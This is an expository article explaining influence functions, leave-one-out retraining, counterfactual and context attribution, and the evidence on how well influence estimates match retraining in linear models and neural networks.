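# Instance-based explanation of neural models: influence functions, counterfactual explanations and their limits

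## Explaining an output by an example: the basic ideas

An instance-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing a case. The case may be a record from the model's training data, a passage from the text supplied with the question, or an altered version of the input that would have led to a different output. The approach belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. It has no settled name, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, treats "example-based", "record-based" and "case-based" as synonyms.

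A bank might use a language model to decide on loans. The model reads an applicant's form, bank statements and a letter from their employer, then returns "approve" or "refuse". An applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused and asks why. The bank could point to past applicants in the training data who earned about as much and failed to repay, if a model trained without their records would have approved the loan. It could point to a sentence in the employer's letter about the end of a contract, if the same model would have approved the loan without that sentence. Or it could describe a hypothetical applicant, identical except for an income of £45,000, whom the model would have approved. The two incomes come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which brought this last kind of answer into explainable AI.

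All three answers can be true of the same refusal, but they need different evidence and are useful to different people. An answer that points to a training record, for example, is more useful to a developer, who can delete the record, than to the applicant.

### Training, loss and retraining

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to predict a chair's height from its weight, using measurements of four chairs: 3 kg and 60 cm, 8.5 kg and 85 cm, 9 kg and 90 cm, and 9.5 kg and 95 cm. The model is a straight line, and its two parameters are the slope and the intercept. A loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, here by the squared difference between predicted and real height. Training means finding parameters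 that make the average loss over the training examples small. For these chairs, the best line has a slope of about 5.1 and an intercept of about 44.

A formula gives the best parameters for a straight line, but there is none for a neural network, which may have billions of parameters, so developers use gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many times. For example, a line through the middle of the chair data with a slope of 4 is too shallow. Its loss falls as the slope rises, so the next step makes it steeper.

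Near the best parameters the gradient is almost zero, so the important quantity is curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. With many parameters, curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, because the loss may bend sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. Curvature measures how tightly the data constrain a parameter. Rotating the best line about the centre of the four chairs until its slope is off by 1 raises the average loss by about 6.9. Doing the same with only the three large chairs and their own best line raises it by about 0.17, so nearly all of the constraint on the slope comes from the small chair.

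Retraining means running the training again on changed data. Retraining without the small chair raises the slope to 10 and lowers the intercept to 0. The small chair had made the prediction worse for a new chair of 10 kg and 100 cm. The old line predicts about 95 cm for it and the new line predicts 100 cm, so the squared loss on that chair drops from about 23 to 0.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Its prompt is the text it receives before it responds, such as instructions, documents or demonstrations of the task. The prompt does not change the model's parameters. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes two ways data can shape a model's behaviour: as training data, which determine the parameters, and as context supplied when someone uses the model.

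### Three kinds of instance

Call the input and output that someone wants explained the query. In the loan case it is the applicant's file together with the refusal.

A training example is one item of the data on which developers trained the model. The question it answers is how the loss on the query would change if that item were missing and the developers trained the model again. With $\theta$ for the original parameters, $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after retraining without example $z$, and $L$ for the loss on the query $q$, the answer is

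$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta),$$

the leave-one-out effect. A positive value means that the example helped, since removing it raises the loss. For the small chair the value is about −23. For a model that returns probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the output in question. If the bank's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, and 0.78 after retraining without one past defaulter, the effect of that record is about +0.025. "Helped" is a technical word here: the record supported the refusal, whether or not the refusal was a good decision.

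*Influential Instances*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, treats the model as a function of its training data, whereas most other methods take the model as fixed and vary the input. The chapter calculates that if training takes a day and there are 1,000 examples, retraining the model without each one in turn would take almost three years. Researchers therefore usually rely on a formula called the influence function, which uses gradients and the Hessian to estimate the effect of leaving an example out.

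A context instance is a part of the prompt, such as a document, a sentence or a demonstration. Its effect is the change in the output's probability when someone deletes that part and runs the same model again, with its parameters unchanged. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named this task context attribution and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original response. If deleting the sentence about the contract lowers the probability of "refuse" from 0.80 to 0.20, the drop is about 1.4. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also study how removing parts of a prompt changes the output. Each deletion takes one run of the model and no retraining, so the exact effects can be computed for a short file. For a prompt of many thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, deleting them one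 by one usually takes too much computation, so the effects must again be estimated.

A counterfactual explanation uses a hypothetical input to show how the original input would have to differ for the same model to return another result. Wachter and colleagues prefer the hypothetical input that changes the original as little as possible. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. It does not refer to the training data, and it need not describe the calculation inside the model.

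### What belongs to the family

Definitions of instance-based methods in the literature are narrower than the lists of methods that follow them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) define these methods as those that explain predictions by the model's training examples, but they include the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues. The counterfactual applicant with £45,000 may not be in any dataset, because an algorithm computed that case by altering the real one. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* has the same mismatch, though Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) note that a counterfactual instance need not come from the training set.

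*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives a wider definition that fits the practice better. It counts a method as example-based if its explanation presents a data point or part of one. The paper separates natural examples, which come straight from the training data, from generated ones. Counterfactuals can be either. Instead of computing an imaginary applicant, the bank could look up the most similar real applicant whom the model approves. That example is realistic because it is a real case, but it may be very different from the person who asked.

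Two other families of explanation, feature attribution and component attribution, don't present an example. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) sorts methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, so the applicant might learn that income counted for more than age. Component attribution scores neurons, layers or circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out part of the computation. The third kind of method scores training data. All three use the same techniques (removing things, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation), so their mathematics doesn't distinguish them.

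The border between instance-based explanation and feature attribution is not sharp. A passage in a prompt is part of the input, and Liaw and colleagues connect their deletion scores to older feature-attribution work that erased pieces of an input. Passages and demonstrations count as instances because a person can read one and judge it as evidence, which is hardly possible with a single token.

Within the family, as Poché and colleagues point out, the information in an example depends on how it relates to the query and to the model. The bank might show an applicant the same past applicant's record because the model represents the two files alike, because deleting that record would change the decision, or because the model decides the past applicant's case the other way. The current applicant could conclude something different in each case, so an explanation that omits the relation is close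 to useless.

### Four standards of correctness

Whether an instance is the right one to show depends on the purpose of the explanation. Researchers judge this by one of four standards, often without stating which.

One standard is that an explanation is correct if it predicts the effect of an intervention, meaning a change to the thing it points to. This is the easiest standard to make precise. For a context instance, one deletes the passage and runs the model again; for a hypothetical input, one submits the altered file. For a training example, one has to retrain the model, which developers of large models can rarely afford. One also has to specify the intervention. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture of training data, and argues that an estimate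 for one of these does not justify a conclusion about another. A document's past contribution also does not establish that more of the same would be useful in later training, since the model may already have learned what the document could teach it.

Another standard is relevant content, meaning that the instance should state or imply what the output asserts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it caused the output. A lawyer checking a generated document needs the statute that supports it, whether or not that statute was in the training data. Someone who wants to know why the model produced a false statement needs the source that caused it.

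An instance may also have to resemble the query as the model processes it. Researchers measure this by comparing the intermediate values a network computes for the two inputs, or the gradients the two produce. Human judgement is a poor substitute, as Poché and colleagues illustrate with a person who sees two red, round objects and assumes they were matched by colour when the model relied on shape. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) propose a minimal check, that the training example shown should belong to the class the model predicted for the query. An explanation would fail this check if it used a picture of a dog to justify classifying a similar picture as a cat.

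Finally, the explanation may have to help a person. Wachter and colleagues list what the subject of a decision might want: to understand it, to contest it, or to find out what to change to get a better result. Their list rightly leaves out being convinced. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies found that example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions even when those predictions were wrong. Whether an explanation truer to the model is more useful is an open question according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), because user studies show mixed effects on understanding.

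### When the standards disagree

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, illustrate the most common conflict with a question about pandas, a Python library for tables of data. The prompt contains a passage of documentation correctly stating that the command df.append() works in version 1 of the library, and the model's answer agrees with it. By the standard of relevant content, this is the passage to cite. But deleting it may change almost nothing, because the model had already learned the fact in training, in which case a method based on deletion gives the passage a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, since a user may discard good evidence. One could also argue that the score correctly measures the effect of deletion, and that the mistake is to read "no effect" as "irrelevant". This second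 view seems better, as long as anyone reporting the score explains what it measures.

Conversely, a passage can cause an output without supporting it. Suppose the employer's letter stated that the applicant's contract renews in March, and the model processed this as a contract that ends in March. Deleting the sentence would reverse the refusal, so it passes the test of intervention, but its content does not support the refusal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use misreadings of this kind to argue for tracing causes, since a search for supporting passages might find nothing and leave the error hidden. The same split exists in training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that a plain text search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding those that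 influence the model.

The training examples most similar to a query can also differ from those whose removal most affects its prediction. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the training example that the influence function ranked highest shared the query's predicted class only 37% of the time on average, against 99.6% for a measure that compares the directions of gradients. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed up to 20 of a test image's nearest neighbours, as measured in the network's last layer, and retrained. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the predicted label changed for at most 1% of the test images. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), it changed for 19 to 23%, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one, so the changes look more like ordinary variation between training runs than an effect of removing the neighbours.

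Anyone with access to the bank's model can enter the £45,000 figure and see the decision change. The statement may be exactly right about the model but still not help an applicant on a fixed pension. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals when the closest one involves something the person cannot change.

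## Influence as the effect of removing a training example

Statisticians studied the effect of deleting single data points long before anyone did so with neural networks. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measured how far the estimated coefficients of a regression move when one observation is removed. It compared this movement with the confidence region, the set of coefficient values compatible with the data at a chosen level. A deletion that moved the estimate to the edge of the 50% region might be cause for concern, and Cook preferred the estimate to stay well within the 10% region whichever observation was deleted.

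One of Cook's examples used employment data for 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, to the edge of the 35% confidence region. 1956 had the largest error after adjusting for how much error to expect at each point, but deleting it moved the coefficients much less. An observation can fit badly and still have little influence, because influence also depends on how unusual its inputs are.

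Three years earlier, Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, had treated influence as a derivative: the rate at which an estimate changes when a vanishingly small amount of data is added at some value. As that value gets more extreme, the rate grows without limit for an average but stays bounded for a median, which is why a few extreme values can ruin an average and barely affect a median. In 1980, Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, connected this derivative to the finite change caused by Cook's deletion, on datasets as small as 24 observations.

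Machine learning researchers are usually interested in the loss on a query rather than the coefficients. The leave-one-out effect, $L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta)$, is defined for each pair of training example and query, so the same example can help with one query and hurt with another. The rest of the training procedure has to stay fixed. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard specify the same settings and even the same random initialisation. Initialisation makes no difference to a model with a single best set of parameters, but it can completely change the measured effect for a neural network.

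Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the derivative into modern machine learning as a substitute for retraining. Cook and Weisberg had already given the formula for the derivative of the parameters in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Koh and Liang added a practical way to compute it for models with thousands of parameters or more, and tested whether it still worked for such models.

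### Deriving the influence function

Let $R(u)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples at parameters $u$, so that $\theta$ is the $u$ that minimises $R$. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_u \; \{ R(u) + \epsilon\, L(z,u) \}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels $z$ and gives $\theta_{-z}$. As $\epsilon$ decreases from $0$ to $-1/n$, $z$ counts for less and the model follows a continuous path from the original to $\theta_{-z}$. The influence function approximates this path by a straight line with the same initial direction and speed.

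To find that direction, start from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Both terms depend on $\epsilon$ through $\theta_\epsilon$, and the second also depends on it directly, which gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z,\theta_\epsilon)\right] \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

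At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first is the Hessian $H$ of the training loss. Solving for the derivative,

$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Removing the example means moving $\epsilon$ by $-1/n$, so the estimated parameter change is

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

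By the chain rule, a small parameter change alters the query's loss by the query's gradient times that change. This gives the influence score:

$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A positive score means that the example helped, as with the leave-one-out effect. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention: removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Koh and Liang, and later Zhu and Cangelosi in their review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking the sign convention first, because a positive score can mark a helpful example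 in one paper and a harmful example in another.

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would only measure whether the two gradients point the same way. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, where the other examples do little to keep the parameters from moving when $z$ is removed. Koh and Liang tested the effect of this weighting on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left $H^{-1}$ out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s.

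The derivation needs several assumptions. The training loss must have a unique minimum, since otherwise retraining could lead to different parameters, and training must have reached it, since otherwise the gradient at $\theta$ is not zero. The loss must have second derivatives and $H$ must be invertible, which fails if the loss is perfectly flat in some direction. Koh and Liang guarantee both the unique minimum and the inverse by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no flat bottom. Finally, removing the example must have only a small effect on the parameters and the curvature, because the formula drops the term $\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\theta_\epsilon)$, the example's own share of the curvature. A large $n$ makes the weight change of $-1/n$ small but does not guarantee a small effect.

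### Computing the score without the inverse Hessian

Gradients are easy to obtain because every training step computes them. The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. Forming it takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes another $p^3$. Koh and Liang's classifier for the ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries, which is manageable. A model with a billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ entries, too many even to store.

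However, the score requires only the vector $s = H^{-1}v$, not the whole inverse, where $v$ is the gradient of the query's loss. Each training example's score is the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient, divided by $n$. Computing $s$ is computationally intensive, but it is done only once per query because the same $s$ is used for every training example.

Two methods find $s$ using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector. Computing it takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require forming the full matrix.

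Conjugate gradient finds $H^{-1}v$ by minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, whose gradient $Ht - v$ is zero exactly where $t = H^{-1}v$. The method starts with a guess for $t$ and improves it, using one Hessian-vector product per step. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. However, every step goes through all $n$ training examples.

LiSSA, which Koh and Liang adapted from work by Agarwal and colleagues on optimisation, avoids that by using a random example, or a small random batch, at each step. Starting from $r_0 = v$, it repeats

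$$r_j = v + (I - \tilde H_j)\, r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the sampled data and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, and ignoring the sampling noise, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. If the curvature were 3, the sequence would be 1, −1, 3, −5 and would never settle, so the loss has to be scaled down first. If it were 0.01, the right answer would be 100 and the sequence would have reached only about 64 after a hundred steps. Flat directions are slow, and neural networks have many of them. Zhu and Cangelosi put the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products, and describe a successor, EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer in a form that is easy to invert.

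In Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits, LiSSA was accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps. Together, these repeats sampled 50,000 examples, fewer than the 55,000 in the training set. A single repeat was noisier but still found the most influential images.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang compared influence scores with actual retraining on three kinds of model. One was a digit classifier that used logistic regression, a linear model that returns probabilities and has a convex loss. They picked a test image that it got wrong, then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

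Another model, the support vector machine, violates the assumption that the loss has second derivatives. This classifier looks for a wide margin between two classes, and its loss has a sharp corner with a straight line on either side. Because the straight parts have no curvature, the formula could not account for how close an example was to the corner, and it greatly overestimated the effects. Koh and Liang kept the trained model and rounded off the corner only for the influence calculation. Among the 100 most influential examples, the estimates then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining (1 would be a perfect linear relation), and a much rounder corner still gave 0.91.

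The hardest case was a small convolutional neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the Hessian was not positive definite, meaning the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian's diagonal. The correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86.

This last number encouraged many people to use influence functions on neural networks, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem. The network was tiny even by 2017 standards. For each removal, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, which keeps the new model near the old one and favours a method based on small changes. A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes are the right size. Later comparisons with retraining found much larger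 discrepancies in neural networks.

In one application of influence functions, Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish on 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels, and the other retrained only the top layer of Inception, a large image network. Both recognised the same photograph of a fish. For the pixel-based model, the influential training images were those closest to that photograph in pixels, and fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly hurt it. For the Inception model, pixel distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. An image that is helpful in the technical sense may therefore look like a poor explanation to a person, who would expect to see a fish.

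Koh and Liang also used influence to attack the Inception model. The derivative of the influence score with respect to a training image's pixels shows which small edits would most raise the loss on a chosen test image. The model originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. By imperceptibly editing one of the 1,800 training images and retraining, they flipped the prediction on 57% of those 591. Editing two images flipped 77%, and editing ten flipped all but one. Because the predictions changed after actual retraining, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a plausible-looking list of examples would be. But they retrained only the top layer, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression on fixed features, so the result covers only the convex case.

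Koh and Liang planted an error in a hospital dataset to test whether influence scores could find it. Of the 24 children under ten in the training data, 3 had been readmitted to hospital. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not expose the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. For a child the model got wrong, the influence scores of the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted improved the prediction, while the other three made it worse.

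Finally, they reversed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked every email by its influence on its own loss. Checking the emails in that order would have found the reversed labels faster than checking them at random or with the highest loss first. This is useful for cleaning data, though it tests the ranking and not the accuracy of any single score.

### Four chairs

The approximation can be very inaccurate even when a problem meets the convexity assumptions. In Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's example of four chairs, removing the small chair raises the least-squares prediction for a new 10 kg chair by 4.77 cm, from 95.2 to 100 cm. The influence function estimates a change of 0.065 cm, which is too small by a factor of 73.

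The reason is leverage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of notes on regression, defines the leverage of a data point as its influence on its own fitted value, or how far the line at that point moves for each unit by which the measured value moves. With one input variable, the leverage of point $i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

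The mean weight is 7.5 kg, so for the small chair this is $0.25 + 20.25/27.5 = 0.986$. The line passes close to that chair's data point wherever the point is, and here it misses by only 0.41 cm. The chair's gradient is very small because it is proportional to this miss. The influence function uses that gradient and the full Hessian, so it predicts a small effect.

Cook's paper contains the exact answer. In least squares, removing point $i$ changes the coefficients by the first-order estimate divided by $1 - h_i$. For the small chair that is $0.0651/0.0136 = 4.77$. The same calculation for all four chairs shows that the ranking goes wrong as well as the size:

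| Chair removed | Leverage | Estimated change in prediction (cm) | Actual change (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.986 | +0.07 | +4.77 |
| 8.5 kg | 0.286 | +0.88 | +1.24 |
| 9 kg | 0.332 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| 9.5 kg | 0.395 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

Someone using influence scores to find the chair that most affects the prediction would wrongly pick the 9.5 kg chair and rank the small chair third. Cook's measure, which includes the division by $1 - h_i$, correctly puts the small chair first, with a value of about 72 compared with less than 0.5 for each of the others.

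Gradually reducing the small chair's training weight shows where the linear estimate departs from the actual change in the prediction. At half weight, the prediction has moved by 0.06 cm. At a tenth it has moved by 0.52 cm, and at a hundredth by 2.7 cm. Nearly all of the change comes at the end, because even with little training weight, the small chair fixes the slope better than three large chairs of almost equal weight. The derivative at the start is correct, but it estimates the effect of removal poorly because removal takes away the example's curvature along with its gradient.

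Estimating the change in loss adds a further error. For a real chair of 10 kg and 100 cm, removal lowers the squared loss by 22.8, and the influence score is −0.62. Correcting the parameter change for leverage gives −45.6, twice the true effect, because the chain rule also treats the loss as a straight line, but the loss flattens out as the prediction approaches 100 cm. It is safer to compute the new prediction from the corrected parameters and then take its loss.

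Four chairs are an extreme case, but the same problem occurs in ordinary classifiers. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regressions on photographs, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects. They also underestimated the effect of removing a single mislabelled photograph that had been planted in the training data. Rubinstein and Hopkins corrected the estimates by replacing each example's estimated parameter change with a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data and so keeps the term that the derivation dropped. For logistic regression, this again means dividing by one minus a form of leverage, which takes almost no extra computation. The corrected estimates closely followed the results of retraining.

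A Newton step gives the exact effect of removing a training example in least squares, but only an approximation in logistic regression. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyzes the accuracy of this approximation when the inputs are random and there are many more examples than parameters. When one example is removed from the training set of a model with $d$ parameters, the influence function's typical error is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the Newton step's, ignoring logarithmic factors.

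In least squares, the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples. This helps explain why Koh and Liang saw such close agreement on handwritten digits, where they had seven times as many images as parameters. They also used regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which adds curvature that remains when an example is removed. In the 2025 experiments, the ordinary influence function was also accurate when data was plentiful or regularisation was strong. On a dog and fish dataset with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, it was accurate only with strong regularisation. Koh and Liang's attack could still succeed on that kind of problem because each step used only the sign of the derivative for each pixel and then retrained the model, so the size of the estimate did not matter.

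## What influence estimates measure in neural networks

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network with only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether larger networks behave the same way. They varied the network's depth and width, the query, and the weight decay, a form of regularisation. They compared influence scores with the results of retraining, mostly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the training examples in the same order as retraining does, even if the scores are the wrong size.

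Their smallest experiments trained networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because they could compute the exact Hessian of networks that small. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a depth of eight layers also lowered it considerably.

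The image classifier experiments used the 40 most influential training images for each query. On MNIST, with weight decay and the highest-loss test image as the query, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's, 0.51 for LeNet (44,000 parameters) and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. With a query of median loss, LeNet's correlation dropped to 0.29. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it, so weight decay does not always help. Even for one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query, and it fell sharply when the experiments used training images with middling scores instead of the top ones.

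The correlations were below 0.15 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, but the retraining there was unreliable. Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues removed an image and then continued training from the existing parameters. When they continued for the same two epochs (passes through the data) without removing an image, the loss on one query fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

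Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width, but agreement fell sharply in larger image networks. The loss on the query fluctuated during retraining, which suggested that the model had left the minimum around which the influence function is computed. They suspected that the retraining procedure caused much of the apparent fragility. The claim about depth in small networks therefore looks weak, but the poor agreement in large ones still needs an explanation.

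### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues explained why influence estimates differ from leave-one-out retraining by dividing the difference into five parts. They started from retraining with a fresh initialisation and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched what influence software computes.

The warm-start gap is the difference between continuing training from the existing parameters (a warm start) and training from scratch (a cold start). An influence function describes the neighbourhood of the existing parameters, so it is closer to a warm start. Both starts lead to the same parameters in regularised logistic regression, but usually not in a neural network, where the result depends on the initialisation.

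Damping causes the proximity gap. Adding $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as penalising movement away from the existing parameters. In a direction with curvature $h$, damping multiplies the estimated movement by $h/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the movement is half its undamped size in a direction of curvature 0.001, and an eleventh in a direction of curvature 0.0001.

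The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose a model has one parameter, a constant prediction for the training values 2, 4, 6 and 8, with squared loss. The best constant is 5, but training stopped at 4. Removing the 8 lowers the best constant by 1, to 4. Continued training without the 8 therefore leaves the parameter where it is, and the 8 appears to have no influence, because the effect of removing it cancels the rise of 1 that finishing the training would have produced. Bae and colleagues regard that rise as a nuisance, which it clearly is for someone asking about the 8.

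The fourth part, linearisation error, is the error from approximating a curved path with a straight line. The last, solver error, comes from computing the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately, for example by stopping LiSSA early.

Only linearisation and the solver produce errors in the ordinary sense. Bae and colleagues call the other three "gaps" because each replaces the effect of retraining with a different quantity that has its own exact value.

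### The proximal Bregman response function

With all three gaps included, the exact answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $f(u,x_i)$ be the model's output for training input $x_i$ at parameters $u$, and let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. For the removal of example $z$, the PBRF is

$$\arg\min_u \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(u,x_i),\, f(\theta,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z,u) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert u-\theta\rVert^2 \right\}.$$

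The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ lies above a straight-line extension of the loss from the old output $y'$:

$$D_i(y,y') = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y') - \nabla \ell_i(y')^\top (y-y'),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output. For squared loss this is just the squared difference between the new and old predictions. For a classifier, minimising it amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the real labels. The trained model is already optimal by this measure, so unfinished training no longer matters.

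The second term has a minus sign, so it favours parameters with a higher loss on $z$, which is how the objective represents removing $z$. The third term, the damping, keeps the new parameters near the old ones.

In the example with four numbers, the objective without damping is $(u-4)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(u-8)^2$, which has its minimum at about 2.67. The PBRF therefore shows an effect of the 8, whereas continued training showed none. The influence function gives an estimate of 3, and the difference of 0.33 is linearisation error.

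Linearisation error can be large. In the four-chairs example, all three gaps are zero, so the PBRF gives the true effect of removing the small chair, and the influence function's large error comes entirely from linearisation.

### Agreement with retraining and with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in most language models. For logistic regression, all five were small. For the neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence contributed most.

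They also correlated the influence function's predicted changes in test loss on MNIST with the changes each procedure produced. The comparison used one multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and four convolutional networks.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF | PBRF (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
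| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Each model had only 20 deletions, few enough that chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.44 in either direction. The MLP's correlation of −0.55 is beyond that, but its rank correlation was 0.01, so a few extreme deletions probably account for the result. It doesn't establish that influence scores are negatively related to the effects of retraining. The scores had no clear relation to retraining in this test, whereas their correlations with the PBRF are too high to be chance. LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 shows, however, that the ordering can be mediocre even when the ordinary correlation is very high.

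These results show much weaker agreement with retraining than Basu and colleagues found for small networks. A likely reason is that Basu and colleagues mostly tested the training examples with the highest scores, whose removal should have the largest effects, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones. In practice, people usually look only at the highest-scoring examples, so the random test may be harsher than necessary, but it is a better test of the claim that a score estimates the effect of removing any given example.

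### How long a prediction lasts

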